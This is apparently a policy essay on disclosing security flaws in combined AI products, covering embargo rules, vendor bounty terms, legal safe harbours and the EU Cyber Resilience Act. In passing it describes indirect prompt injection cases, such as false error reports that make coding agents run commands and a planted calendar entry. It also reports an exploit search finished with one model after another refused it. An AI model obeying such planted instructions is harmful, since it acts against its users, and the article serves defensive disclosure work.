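The 37.3-day average has a related weakness. It includes only repairs that maintainers had finished, and the slowest repairs were the least likely to be finished by the end. Shi and colleagues classified 41 of the flaws as repaired and 12 as not repaired. If their two averages cover those groups, the average for all 53 would be about 50 days even if maintainers had repaired the other 12 on the study's last day:

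(41 × 37.3 + 12 × 92.3) ÷ 53 ≈ 50 days

So a typical completed repair fits within 45 days, but the average delay for the whole group was longer. The average doesn't show what share of flaws would have met a particular deadline, because a few very slow repairs can raise it considerably.

Both figures count from when the flaw became public, so neither measures a private disclosure period. Maintainers may work faster once a flaw is public, but some may have known about it privately for weeks before that. The figures are more useful as evidence that some MCP developers leave known flaws open for months than as a basis for choosing between 30, 45 and 90 days.

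One reason for the delay is that the repairs were fairly large. Shi and colleagues found that the average fix changed about 204 lines of code across three or four files. A maintainer who works on a server in their spare time might struggle to write and test a fix that size in 30 days, even with an AI tool to help.

Most of the 24 flaws collected in *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* lacked an exact publication date. Where a source gave only the year, the dataset recorded 1 January, so 14 flaws appear to date from January 2025. Repair times calculated from those dates could be wrong by almost a year.

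Judging by Anthropic's figures, reports can accumulate much faster than fixes. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects and knew of fixes for 629, or about 12%. The final share may be higher, because some reports were recent and Anthropic may not know about every fix. If many maintainers are overwhelmed, the main effect of a shorter deadline will be that more flaws become public before they are fixed, though fixes may also arrive somewhat faster.

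Anthropic has also been slow to enforce its own deadline. In June 2026 the security company VulnCheck pointed out that ten of Anthropic's findings had passed 90 days without publication and that 168 more would within a month. In November Anthropic acknowledged that some serious flaws were still overdue and gave the maintainers of the affected software another 30 days. Maintainers who see this may reasonably doubt that the next deadline is final. The extra time could still have protected users if the maintainers were close to finishing their fixes, but Anthropic did not say whether they were.

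### Servers that disappear before the deadline

A 90-day clock may also outlast the faulty product. In Padilla's July 2026 scan, 41.6% of the MCP servers were gone within three days. Padilla attributes this to temporary deployments, such as test versions that developers put online for a few hours, and to services that restart or lose their connection.

Publishing the address of a server that has gone offline for good helps nobody, though copies of its code may be running elsewhere. The servers that Padilla rated critical were more likely to stay online, with only nine of 41 (22%) disappearing. This suggests that short-lived experiments account for much of the turnover, and that we can't rely on the most dangerous servers to go offline without intervention.

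Padilla reported 68 flaws under 90-day embargoes, each starting on the day he notified the maintainer. He published a flaw only after the maintainer acknowledged it or the embargo expired. When he wrote up the research, 19 were public and 49 were still secret. The research had lasted only about ten weeks, so few of the embargoes can have expired by then, and most of the 19 were probably published early with the maintainer's knowledge. The results for the less responsive maintainers will come from the other 49.

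If a hosted server has no known copies, the researcher could recheck it periodically and tell the hosting company if it is still exposed. For a package that other people download, the clock should be based on the package, not the original server, because copies can remain in use after that server is gone. Padilla's scans covered only servers reachable over the internet, so they don't show how long people keep local servers, such as Claude's desktop extensions, on their own computers.

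### A clock without a fix

A deadline normally pushes the vendor to produce a fix and keeps the details private while the vendor works. If the vendor has refused and nobody else can remove the flaw, the deadline can no longer lead to a fix. Keeping the details private is then useful only if someone is preparing a mitigation or a warning.

Previously, if a vendor announced that it would not fix a flaw, Project Zero immediately published the report with the label "WontFix" and its own assessment of the vendor's answer. It argued that vendors have no reason to object to public discussion of something they don't consider a security flaw. It also thought the practice had encouraged vendors to assess reports more carefully. The November 2026 policy does not list a refusal to fix a flaw among its exceptions, although a vendor can still ask for early publication.

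Immediate publication makes sense when only one vendor is involved, but when there are several, some may still need time. Tenet published six days after its report to Sentry. That may have been long enough to write a warning, but it was probably too short for a coding agent's maker to design and test a confirmation step.

The researcher could set the disclosure date by the slowest mitigation worth waiting for. Suppose the maker of a coding agent can add a confirmation step within three weeks, while a model provider hopes to train a more resistant model within a year. The researcher might wait three weeks for the confirmation step. Waiting a year for the model would leave users exposed to a danger they could reduce in minutes by disconnecting a tool, and the new model might not solve the problem.

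Publishing a flaw that nobody will fix could also help attackers. Project Zero has long argued that its own publications make little difference to attackers, because one flaw is usually only part of an attack and building a working attack takes skill and money. But it makes an exception for design flaws and other weaknesses that need little further work, which attackers are more likely to reuse. Many prompt injections are weaknesses of this kind. For example, LayerX's calendar entry used ordinary language, so anyone who read a full description could have written another one.

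Researchers have good reason to separate the warning from the complete demonstration. The first announcement can leave out the exact text of the attack, as Rehberger's 2025 post on ChatGPT's image leak did. Researchers can publish the demonstration after the mitigations have reached users, or give it privately to security teams that need to test their defences.

Leaving out the text gives only limited protection, but attackers may also find the combination without any announcement. If users can protect themselves immediately and no vendor is working on anything better, most of the reason to wait 90 days is gone.

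## Who can hold back publication when the parties disagree?

Announcing a disclosure date does not oblige anyone else to accept it. One vendor may want more time, while another may publish early because its own fix is ready. Whether a vendor can delay the researcher's publication depends on what the researcher has agreed to and on the law, which applies regardless of any agreement. An *embargo* is an agreement among the informed parties to keep a flaw secret until a set date or event, and it applies only to those who accept it. A contract, such as the terms of a bug bounty, can make silence a condition of payment or legal protection.

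| Source of the restriction | Whom it restricts | What breaking it can cost |
|---|---|---|
| Embargo | The parties that accepted it | Other parties' cooperation in later cases |
| Contract | The people and companies that accepted its terms | The bounty, a promise not to sue, or sometimes a claim for damages |
| Law | Everyone it covers | A lawsuit or prosecution |

When a vendor asks a researcher to wait for its fix, it is usually asking for an embargo, even if the request sounds like a legal demand. CERT/CC describes an embargo as a courtesy from the reporter or coordinator to the vendor, unless the parties have made a binding agreement.

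### How an embargo begins

CERT/CC has also tried to write down the rules that usually go unspoken. *Designing Vultron* (Householder, 2022) proposes a voluntary protocol for disclosure among several parties. It answers most of the questions that come up when they disagree about a publication date.

Every case starts without an embargo. Suppose the researcher who found the flaw in the furniture retailer's AI assistant asks the platform to keep it secret until noon on 1 March. The proposal must name an exact end time, and the embargo begins only when the platform accepts it. If the platform refuses or doesn't answer within a reasonable time, the researcher may publish immediately, though Householder recommends trying again first.

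The researcher may withhold the report until the platform accepts the proposed terms. Under Vultron, a researcher who sends the report while a proposal is open accepts its terms, even if the platform wrote them. A vendor's published default period also counts as a proposal, so a researcher who sends a report without mentioning a date accepts that period. Naming a date in the first message is therefore safer.

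Anyone in the case can later propose a different date. The existing embargo stays in force while the others consider the change and if they reject it. The parties may not use repeated extensions to delay publication indefinitely.

The researcher brings in the MCP server's author by offering the existing embargo, and sends the report only after the author accepts. The author can then ask to change the embargo. In CERT/CC's newer Vultron documentation, the case owner can also set an embargo before inviting anyone, and each invited party decides whether to accept it. This suits a flaw in a combination of products, because the researcher can offer all the parties the same date on the same day.

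### When the parties want different lengths

Under Vultron, the shortest proposal takes effect first. If the researcher proposes *n* days and the platform proposes *m*, the embargo initially lasts

*L* = min(*n*, *m*) days.

Householder treats an embargo as a series of one-day agreements. If the researcher wants 30 days and the platform wants 90, both are willing to keep the flaw secret on each of the first 30 days and disagree only about the days after that. The platform can accept 30 days and use them to argue for more, rather than insist on 90 and risk having no embargo at all.

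When there are more than two proposals, the parties consider them from shortest to longest and stop at the first one they reject. Suppose the proposals are 30, 60 and 90 days, and the model provider wants 60. The 30-day embargo takes effect, and the parties then consider 60. If they accept it, they consider 90. If the researcher refuses 60, the embargo ends on day 30.

This rule favours whoever wants to publish soonest, usually the researcher. Householder justifies it on practical grounds, because the researcher already has the information and could have published it without telling any vendor. This justification is less convincing when the party pushing to publish is a vendor that has finished its own repair. Early publication does that vendor little harm but puts the customers of slower vendors at risk.

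Some vendors have a fixed policy of publishing quickly. If a vendor always publishes within seven days and the embargo has three weeks left, the other parties could ask it to accept the longer embargo, delay telling it for two weeks, shorten the embargo, or let it learn of the flaw when everyone else does. CERT/CC considers the last option nearly always the worst. Householder suggests similar treatment for companies known to leak reports, and accepts that the least trustworthy may have to wait until publication to learn of the flaw.

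### How a party leaves, and what ends an embargo

A party may leave an embargo at any time and for any reason. The embargo continues for the others, who should stop sending the departing party information about the case. Householder asks a departing party to say whether it will keep the secret, and recommends keeping it even if the party has stopped working on the flaw. The only penalty for leaving is that others may trust the party less next time. CERT/CC advises against punishing people suspected of a leak.

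Several events can end the embargo for everybody before the agreed date:

| Event | Effect under Vultron |
|---|---|
| Information about the flaw, or code that exploits it, becomes public | The embargo must end immediately |
| Attackers are using the flaw | The embargo should end early |
| Attackers have code that exploits the flaw | The embargo should end early |
| Attackers know the technical details | The embargo may end early |
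| Enough vendors have fixes ready | The embargo may end early, even if other vendors are not ready |

The parties can't start a new embargo once the flaw or an exploit for it is public, or once there is evidence that attackers are using it. When an embargo ends, the parties are free to publish but don't have to.

No formula determines how many vendors are "enough". Householder suggests considering their market share, how long their customers need to install a fix, and the possible harm to public safety. In the furniture retailer's case, a confirmation step from the platform might be enough by itself if it would protect most customers, even if the model provider had not finished training a more resistant model.

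It is harder to decide when an AI flaw has become public. Tenet's false error reports and LayerX's calendar entry both use indirect prompt injection, a well-known technique, and differ mainly in the products involved. If any public account of the technique made the flaw public, no such flaw could be embargoed. The parties should therefore agree at the start that the embargo covers the particular combination of products and what an attacker can do with it.

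### Meltdown and Spectre

The processor flaws Meltdown and Spectre show how hard it is to keep many companies to one date. Processors save time by starting some work before they know whether a program will need it. The flaws let a program use traces of that work to read memory it should not have access to. Google's Project Zero first reported the problem to the chipmakers Intel, AMD and Arm on 1 June 2017. Makers of operating systems and cloud services also had to change their software, so more companies learned of the flaws. The companies eventually agreed to publish on 9 January 2018, long after Project Zero's usual 90-day deadline.

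The companies had to publish six days early, on 3 January 2018, after public work on Linux drew attention to the flaws. Linux developers work largely in public, and in late 2017 outsiders began to wonder why they were hurrying through a major change to how Linux separates its own memory from that of ordinary programs. On 26 December an AMD engineer wrote on a public mailing list that AMD's processors did not need the change, and his explanation mentioned the processor behaviour behind the flaws. On 2 January The Register, a technology news site, reported that the developers were making the change because of a serious flaw in Intel's processors.

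Outsiders had worked out much of the secret from the fixes, without seeing any of the confidential reports. Under Vultron, which came later, the embargo would have ended at the same point. The early publication most hurt those outside the embargo, such as the developers of OpenBSD, a smaller operating system. They could start work only after the flaws were public, while the largest companies had had months to prepare.

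### How a public fix reveals the flaw

People needed weeks to interpret the Linux changes, but AI agents can now do much of this work in minutes. A case from August 2026 concerns cohttp, a library for building web servers in the programming language OCaml. An attacker could encode part of a web address to read files outside the folder a website was supposed to serve. The release notice, *Cohttp 6.3.0 released (OSEC-2026-16)*, credits Sapphire Livingstone with finding and reporting the flaw.

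Anil Madhavapeddy, one of the developers who fixed the flaw, gives a first-hand account in *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (2026). He recalls posting the proposed fix publicly so that more people could review it. Within about ten minutes, his own website received requests that matched the flaw. He concluded that automated systems were watching public code for security fixes.

OCaml's official advisory, *OSEC-2026-16* (2026), dates the report to 11 August, the public fix to 14 August and the corrected release to 20 August. If those dates are right, the requests arrived six days before users could install the corrected release. Madhavapeddy's post, dated 22 August, says the release came out that day, but this discrepancy doesn't affect the ten-minute gap.

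The link between the fix and the requests is less certain. Automated scanners have sent similar requests to websites for years, so the timing could be a coincidence. Logs from other sites that use cohttp would be stronger evidence, especially if they showed a sudden increase after the fix appeared.

Madhavapeddy's own experiment is better evidence that attackers need very little information. Before examining the fix in detail, he asked an AI agent running DeepSeek V4 Pro only to look for problems in how the affected code handled file paths. The agent found several related flaws and took less than a minute to create a working attack on a test server. Anthropic's Claude Fable had refused the same task, so one provider's safeguards did not prevent the search.

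He also cites a study by Fang and colleagues in which an agent based on GPT-4, a much older model, tried to exploit 15 known flaws. It succeeded with 13 of them (87%) when it had a public description of the flaw and one (7%) when it did not. The sample is small. Keeping a description secret also probably protects users less than the study suggests, because attackers can use current models, which are far better at finding flaws without help.

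Attackers have also been quick to exploit flaws in AI software. The Hacker News (2026) reports that they began using a flaw in LMDeploy, a toolkit for running language models, less than 13 hours after its disclosure. The maintainers' advisory had named the faulty function and the missing check. Madhavapeddy reports that attackers first tried to exploit a flaw in marimo, a programming tool, nine hours after the advisory, even though nobody had published a working demonstration, and that the delay was 20 hours for Langflow, a tool for building AI applications.

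A fix can also reveal work that others still have to do. According to the release notice, cohttp's developers added a function for cleaning up web addresses but did not apply it everywhere by default, because existing applications might depend on the old behaviour. Developers whose applications use the address to decide who may see a page, such as an administration page, must add the function themselves. There was a similar delay at Debian, a widely used version of Linux. After the new release came out, Debian's *CVE-2026-82481* still listed every version of cohttp distributed with Debian as vulnerable.

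The same problem can arise when several AI companies share a weakness. Suppose three companies are each adding a confirmation step before their coding agents run commands found in error reports. If one company releases its change with a clear explanation, attackers can try the attack on the other two agents that day, so the first release effectively sets the publication date for all three. Householder warns about this risk when parties split one case into several with different dates, and often considers it better to keep them together.

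The companies could reduce the risk by releasing their changes at the same time and reviewing the code privately beforehand. Private review lets fewer people look for mistakes, which is why Madhavapeddy had posted his fix publicly. A company that runs a hosted service can often make the change first on its own servers, where outsiders can't read the code, though they may still notice a new confirmation step.

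### What one vendor's terms can forbid

An embargo can end when circumstances change, but contract terms may not allow this. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025), Anthropic asks researchers not to reveal a flaw to the public or any third party "until you have received prior written notice from us". Its bug bounty terms of May 2026 include nearly the same condition. Neither document sets a deadline for Anthropic to give permission, although Anthropic sets deadlines for other companies when it reports flaws in their products.

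Anthropic says in its policy that it supports publication and wants only to coordinate the timing. It adds that "Researchers are free to report similar vulnerabilities in other services", and asks anyone who finds a flaw affecting several AI services to report it to each one separately. So a researcher who finds the same kind of programming error in Claude and in a competitor's assistant is still free under these terms to report the competitor's error.

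Anthropic's policy is less clear about a single flaw that spans two companies' products. LayerX could not have explained the calendar attack to Desktop Commander's author without describing how Claude passes information between extensions. The policy doesn't settle whether that author is part of an "affected organization" that Anthropic wants researchers to tell, or a third party that must not hear about the flaw without permission. Salt Labs would not have had this problem with its 2023 findings, because it could describe PluginLab's mistake without mentioning the one in ChatGPT.

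A researcher can avoid the uncertainty by asking for written permission to contact the other parties and naming them in the request. Under the bounty terms, Anthropic may also share a report with third parties that need it to fix a flaw. This would get the information to the right people, but Anthropic would decide when they receive it.

If Anthropic declines a report because the product works as intended, the researcher should ask for written notice at the same time. A company that does not think a vulnerability exists has little reason to keep it secret. But neither document says that a refusal automatically frees the researcher to publish. OX Security did not face this problem because Anthropic did not object to its plan to publish.

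These conditions may not work like an ordinary contract. Under its policy, Anthropic presumes that researchers who follow the conditions are acting in good faith, and it offers not to sue people it believes acted in good faith. A researcher who publishes without permission may lose that protection, but this alone doesn't make the publication illegal. A researcher who has also accepted a bounty platform's terms or signed a separate agreement could face greater consequences.

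OpenAI's published rules say less about whether researchers must stay silent. Its page for reporting security incidents says that information "must be shared unconditionally", and Anthropic likewise requires reports to be unconditional and free of threats. These requirements are probably meant mainly to prevent people from demanding money, but a vendor might argue that a fixed publication date is also a condition. Anthropic's policy offers some reassurance because it asks researchers to include any publication plans in their reports.

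OpenAI keeps more freedom for itself when it finds a flaw in someone else's product. Its policy for such cases lets it publish without the vendor's consent, for example if the vendor is unlikely to act or the two disagree about the flaw's severity. An outside researcher could reasonably ask OpenAI for the same freedom.

A company's terms can also restrict what people say about products it doesn't own. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave selected organisations access to Mythos, a model that is good at finding security flaws. Quartz (2026) reports that partners originally had to keep their findings inside the programme. A partner that found a flaw in another organisation's software could therefore have needed Anthropic's permission to tell the maintainer. In May 2026 Anthropic changed the rules to let partners share findings with regulators, open-source maintainers and the public if they followed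 responsible disclosure standards.

One vendor's terms can prevent a researcher from disclosing a flaw in another vendor's product, but only if the researcher has accepted those terms. The second vendor gains no right to demand silence, and neither vendor can restrict someone who found the flaw independently. Microsoft's bounty guidelines could create the same conflict.

### Whose systems a promise not to sue covers

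Many companies offer researchers a *safe harbour*, a promise not to take legal action against those who follow certain rules. The promise usually covers only the company's own systems. Anthropic's policy excludes systems that a third party owns or runs, even if they use an Anthropic web address. It also lets Anthropic decide, "in our sole determination", whether the researcher acted in good faith.

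Testing a combination of products can involve several companies' systems. If the researcher tested a planted complaint on the furniture retailer's live assistant, the text would pass through the platform, the model and the MCP server, and the test would change the order of the retailer's real complaints. A promise from the model provider would not cover the server or the retailer's records. In Tenet's test of false error reports, permission from Sentry would not have covered the real organisations whose computers ran the test package.

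A researcher who tests on a separate copy with invented records does not need the retailer's permission, but still needs the permission of a server's developer if the server runs only on the developer's computers. OpenAI (2026) makes this the researcher's responsibility in its Safety Bug Bounty, launched in March. The programme accepts reports of third-party prompt injection if the attack works at least half the time, but any testing of MCP risks "must comply with the terms of service of any third parties". A researcher could follow OpenAI's other rules and still break this one by testing a plugin whose developer forbids it.

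In January 2026, the bug bounty company HackerOne introduced an optional safe harbour specifically for AI research, the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*. A company that adopts it promises not to sue researchers over good-faith research or report them for it. The company also lifts any of its terms of service that would prevent the research, a step Anthropic's promise doesn't mention. If somebody else sues the researcher, the company will state on request that the research was in good faith.

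That help could be valuable to a researcher facing a complaint from a plugin's developer, but the developer could still sue, because "third parties are not bound by this safe harbor statement". If the model provider, platform and plugin's developer all adopted the wording, it would cover much of the product, but the deployer would still have to give its own permission.

A company that promises not to sue a researcher might still ban their account. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre argue in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (2024) that AI companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban researchers who expose flaws. Losing an account could prevent a researcher from checking whether a fix works.

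The US government's policy covers more systems but gives weaker protection. In May 2022 the Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. The research must aim to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, and be carried out in a way "designed to avoid any harm to individuals or the public". The resulting information must serve mainly to make that kind of product or its users safer. The policy applies even if the vendor has not offered a safe harbour, and it can cover research on several companies' systems.

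But the policy only guides federal prosecutors. It has no effect on civil claims, according to an analysis published by JD Supra, so a vendor could still sue. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*, an August 2026 review by Disclose.io, adds that the policy expressly gives researchers no right they can enforce in court. The policy deals with how researchers gain access to computers and does not settle when they may publish.

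The policy may not cover every kind of AI research either, a point Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, made in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. The policy refers to a "security flaw or vulnerability", which clearly includes a stolen customer record but may not include an assistant giving harmful advice.

New laws have not filled this gap. The Disclose.io review of ten state bills on advanced AI, four of which had become law, found that none created a safe harbour for good-faith security research that uses an advanced AI model, and none made researchers liable. Federal copyright law restricts breaking the digital locks on protected works. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, the Copyright Office declined to exempt research into AI trustworthiness, partly because it thought the restriction did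 not apply to some common research methods. Researchers can cite that view if somebody threatens to sue, but it is less certain protection than an exemption.

### Publishing after every party has declined

Suppose no contract requires silence, and the model provider, platform and server's author have all declined to act on the researcher's report. No embargo is in force, so under Vultron the researcher may publish.

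The main argument for publishing is that users such as the furniture retailer can protect themselves only if they know about the danger. Publication may also reach affected companies the researcher didn't know about. CERT/CC expects this when a flaw affects many unknown downstream vendors, as a flaw in a widely used AI connection may well do.

Public criticism can also change a vendor's mind. This may have happened when OpenAI began limiting ChatGPT's image leak soon after Rehberger's post on custom GPTs. Vendors often learn from publication that customers care about a problem the vendors had considered acceptable.

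On the other side, Red Hat, which sells open-source software to businesses, argues that publishing before a patch exists lets attackers exploit systems while users are defenceless. Many users will never read the announcement, and others depend on the connection for their work and cannot simply turn it off. Attackers can also easily copy a planted instruction.

Red Hat's argument is strongest when somebody is preparing a patch. When every party has refused to prepare one, the better reason to wait is that one of them might still add a mitigation. The researcher should ask each company directly whether it will, because a company that gives a reply such as "won't fix" may still be willing to limit the harm.

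If no mitigation is coming and users can protect themselves, the researcher has little reason to delay publication. If users can't protect themselves, the researcher has more reason to spend a few weeks looking for a mitigation or asking a coordinator for help. Keeping the flaw secret permanently would be hard to justify in either case, since nobody can know that attackers haven't found it.

Before publishing, the researcher could send each company the final text. CERT/CC recommends giving a vendor that has stopped responding a copy a few days in advance, and the same makes sense for one that has declined. An advance copy gives the company a chance to correct mistakes or prepare advice for customers, but not a right to block publication. The article should also include each company's reason for refusing, so readers can judge it.

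### How much to publish

The researcher does not have to release everything at once:

| Form of publication | What readers receive first | Main advantage | Main disadvantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full publication | An explanation and a working demonstration | Anyone can check the finding and test a defence | Attackers can copy the demonstration |
| Warning without details | The affected products and how to protect them | Users can act before most attackers understand the flaw | Readers cannot judge the evidence or test their protection |
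| Staged release | A warning, with the explanation and demonstration on later dates | Users get a head start and can eventually check everything | Somebody else may publish the missing details first |

Full publication is most useful when people dispute the facts. LayerX and Anthropic gave different explanations for the missing confirmation prompts in the calendar attack. If LayerX had published its permission settings, others could have repeated the test and checked whether the user had turned the prompts off. Defenders would have learned a lot from those settings, which contained little that attackers could use directly.

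A warning without details gives attackers less information, but the cohttp and marimo cases suggest that this protection may last only hours or days. Such warnings therefore work best when users can act on them the same day.

Staged release usually makes the most sense for flaws in combinations of AI products, because turning off a connection can take minutes while testing a new confirmation step may take weeks. In the furniture retailer's case, the researcher could first publicly advise companies to prevent their assistants from changing priorities while reading customers' complaints. A week later, the researcher could publish an explanation, the product settings and the success rates. The exact wording of the attack could follow two weeks after that, though security teams that need it could receive it privately sooner. These periods are only examples, and the researcher should release the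 rest sooner if attackers begin using the flaw.

The researcher should announce all the dates in the first warning. Otherwise, a vendor can keep asking for a little more time before the next stage, and the partial announcement permanently replaces the full one.

If other parties know the details, they also have to agree to the stages. A Vultron embargo limits only when the parties may publish, so once it ends, each of them may release everything, including a working demonstration. The researcher therefore needs a separate agreement about the demonstration, which will bind only the parties that accept it.

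## Does any law make one party responsible?

No law in force in December 2026 makes one party responsible for every flaw in a combination of AI products. The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) comes closest. It requires a company that sells a finished product to deal with flaws in all its components, including code that other people wrote. But that duty doesn't start until 11 December 2027, and the act leaves out many hosted services and volunteer projects, which are common in AI products.

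One part of the act has applied since 11 September 2026. It requires companies to tell the authorities when attackers are using a flaw in one of their products. Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues (2026) point out in *Get Ready* that disclosure had until then relied mainly on voluntary cooperation. The duty to notify is separate from any duty to fix the flaw, and neither determines when a researcher may publish.

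### Who counts as the manufacturer

The European Union defines a *manufacturer* as a person or company that develops a product, or has someone else develop it, and markets it under its own name, even if the product is free. In July 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive body, issued guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act. The Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation* describes the guidance as non-binding. *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, a summary of the guidance by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, explains that anyone who assembles components into a new product and markets it under their own name is the manufacturer of the whole product.

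Suppose a software firm sells an office assistant that customers install on their computers, and the assistant contains another developer's MCP server. The firm is the manufacturer of the whole assistant, including the server. It does not have to make the server comply with the act as a separate product, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), another law firm's summary. But from December 2027 it must choose components carefully and handle flaws in them for as long as it supports the assistant, normally at least five years. If the server has a flaw, the firm will have good reason to contact the server's author, but it will still have to deal with the flaw in its assistant.

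Manufacturers will also need a disclosure policy and a contact point that doesn't rely only on automated tools. Some of the AI vendors that Piao and colleagues found had no reporting channel will have to create one if they sell covered products in the EU.

The act is harder to apply when the user combines the products, as in LayerX's calendar attack, where nobody marketed the combination. Still, a manufacturer's risk assessment has to cover reasonably foreseeable uses of its product and the environment in which it runs. A company that invites users to install extensions would struggle to argue that it could not foresee someone combining two of them.

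This could weaken the argument that an attack falls outside a company's threat model. Orrick reports that manufacturers must judge risks by the level of security the act requires, not by their own risk tolerance, commercial strategy or costs. If the available safeguards are inadequate, the manufacturer may have to change the product's design or functions. Anthropic's reported objection that a fix would make Claude less useful might not be enough by itself after December 2027. Anthropic could still argue that the remaining risk was acceptable, since, according to the guidance, no product can be free of risk.

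### Hosted services and volunteers' code

The act applies to software that users obtain and run on their own systems. It normally does not cover software that users access remotely. For example, Addleshaw Goddard says the act covers a phone app but not a web application used only through a browser, unless that application supports a covered product.

The exception is *remote data processing*, which counts as part of a product if the manufacturer is responsible for its design and the product could not perform one of its functions without it. Anthropic's model service probably meets this test for Claude Desktop. If another company's app uses the same model over the internet, the model is probably not part of that app, because the app's maker didn't design it. Schutzwerk's *The new CRA guidance in practice* reaches a similar conclusion about rented cloud storage, but notes that the manufacturer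 still has to assess the storage as carefully as a component. That requirement should also apply to a rented model.

| Part of an AI product | Does the act cover it? |
|---|---|
| Desktop assistant or coding agent that a company markets | Yes |
| The same company's model service, if the assistant needs it | Probably, as part of the assistant |
| Another company's model, used over the internet | Probably not as part of the product, but the manufacturer must assess the risk |
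| Chat service used only in a browser | Normally no |
| MCP server that users reach only over the internet | Normally no |
| Volunteer's free, open-source MCP server | No |
| Open-source kit supported by a foundation | Possibly, under lighter rules |

These distinctions could change which company has to respond to a report. In Tenet's attack through false error reports, the act would probably cover a coding agent installed on a developer's computer but not Sentry's hosted service. The agent's maker would then have a clearer legal duty than Sentry.

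The act also treats open-source software differently if someone makes money from it. It does not cover a volunteer who publishes a free MCP server, even if the project's website has a donation link. According to Orrick, the volunteer becomes a manufacturer by charging for the software, and may become one by using it to sell another service or by requiring users' personal data for most purposes other than security. Hosting other people's code does not by itself make a company such as GitHub responsible for it. A marketplace has duties as a distributor only if it supplies the software commercially.

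Companies and foundations that give lasting support to open-source projects intended for commercial use may count as *open-source software stewards*, which have fewer duties than manufacturers. The foundation that now owns MCP could qualify. The *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, says stewards must report attacks to the extent that they are involved in developing the product. But this duty does not seem to have started yet, since ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* says stewards will use the reporting system "once applicable".

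### Telling a component's maintainer

From December 2027, Article 13(6) will require a manufacturer that finds a flaw in a component to report it to whoever makes or maintains that component. The manufacturer must also deal with the flaw in its own product. If it has written a fix, it must share the code or documentation with the maintainer.

If this rule had applied to the furniture retailer's suppliers, a company that sold an assistant containing a flawed MCP server would have had to tell the server's author about the flaw, rather than quietly correcting only its own copy. The author could then have protected everyone else using the server. The duty applies however the manufacturer discovers the flaw, even if no researcher is involved.

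Under the Commission's guidance, Addleshaw Goddard explains, a manufacturer need not report a flaw to a component's maintainer if it can confirm that the maintainer already knows, if the component no longer has a maintainer, or if the manufacturer no longer relies on the original maintainer for fixes. A company that had copied Anthropic's archived SQLite server would therefore probably not have to report the flaw to Anthropic, but it would have to repair its own copy. Where a maintainer has a disclosure process, the manufacturer should follow it.

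Article 13(6) requires the manufacturer to send information upstream, but not to competitors that use the same component or to the makers of other products involved in the attack. It is unclear whether a model used over the internet counts as a component "integrated in" the product. If it doesn't, the manufacturer has no duty under this rule to tell the model provider. An open-weight model that the manufacturer ships inside its app much more clearly counts as integrated.

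The act will also discourage unannounced fixes like Anomaly's repair of OpenCode. Its annex requires manufacturers to publish information about a flaw, including how users can protect themselves, once a security update is available. In justified cases, they may wait until users have had a chance to install the update.

A separate new EU directive lets people claim compensation for harm from defective products without proving the manufacturer was at fault. According to the EU, a missing security update can lead to such a claim. The directive covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It compensates only individuals, so a hotel whose confidential complaint leaked would have to rely on other laws or a contract.

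### Reporting an attack within 24 hours

Article 14, the part already in force, applies when a manufacturer learns of an *actively exploited vulnerability*. This means there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used the flaw on a system without its owner's permission. A researcher's demonstration on their own computer doesn't count. Tenet's test probably wouldn't count either, because Tenet was not acting maliciously. So most reports in this field would not have triggered the duty.

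Manufacturers must also report *severe incidents*. These include attacks that damage a product's ability to protect sensitive data, or that run malicious code on a user's systems. The deadlines differ only for the final report:

| Report | Actively exploited flaw | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of becoming aware | Within 24 hours of becoming aware |
| Fuller notification | Within 72 hours of becoming aware | Within 72 hours of becoming aware |
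| Final report | Within 14 days after a fix or mitigation becomes available | Within one month after the fuller notification |

The 14-day period starts only when a fix or mitigation is available to users. For an indirect prompt injection that nobody can fix, the final report is due 14 days after the manufacturer adds a mitigation, such as a confirmation step. If the manufacturer never produces one, the report is never due, so Article 14 sets no deadline for a repair.

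The European Union defines a vulnerability as any "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" that a cyber threat can exploit. The definition doesn't depend on what the manufacturer intended, so a manufacturer would have trouble avoiding reporting by saying that its product worked as intended. A model's tendency to follow planted instructions can fairly be called a susceptibility. An attack that runs malicious code on a user's computer could also count as a severe incident, even if the manufacturer denies that there was a flaw.

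If the flaw is in a third party's component, the manufacturer must report it only if attackers have exploited it in the manufacturer's own product. The component's maker must also report it if it has placed the component on the market, according to Applus+ Laboratories' *Cyber Resilience Act Reporting Obligations*. One attack can lead to two reports. The reporting duty covers products already on sale and continues after the manufacturer stops supporting them.

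The law does not limit how a manufacturer can learn of an attack. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* warns that a customer's complaint or a media report can start the 24-hour reporting period. A researcher who finds evidence of a real attack should therefore say so clearly in the report to the manufacturer, because that may start the period too.

Companies report to ENISA and to a national *CSIRT* (computer security incident response team) through a website. Markovic (2026) reported in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* that the website was live in September. A company based in the EU reports to the team in the country where it makes most of its security decisions. A company without a main base in the EU uses the country of its authorised EU representative. If it has no representative, it uses the country of its main importer,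 then that of its main distributor, and finally the country where it has the most users.

The manufacturer must also warn affected users and tell them how to protect themselves. The act sets no deadline in hours for this warning, but if the manufacturer takes too long, the national team may warn users itself.

### What a national coordinator can do

The NIS2 Directive, an EU law on the cybersecurity of important organisations, gives these national teams a role before any attack happens. Under Article 12, each EU country designates one team as coordinator for vulnerability disclosure. If the researcher or the vendor asks, the coordinator acts as an intermediary between them. Its tasks include finding the companies concerned, negotiating disclosure timelines and managing flaws that affect several entities. Researchers can ask to report anonymously.

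This role is similar to CERT/CC's voluntary one, but it has a basis in law. A researcher who found a flaw shared by a European platform, an American model and a small MCP server could ask the coordinator to contact the developers of all three and propose a single disclosure date.

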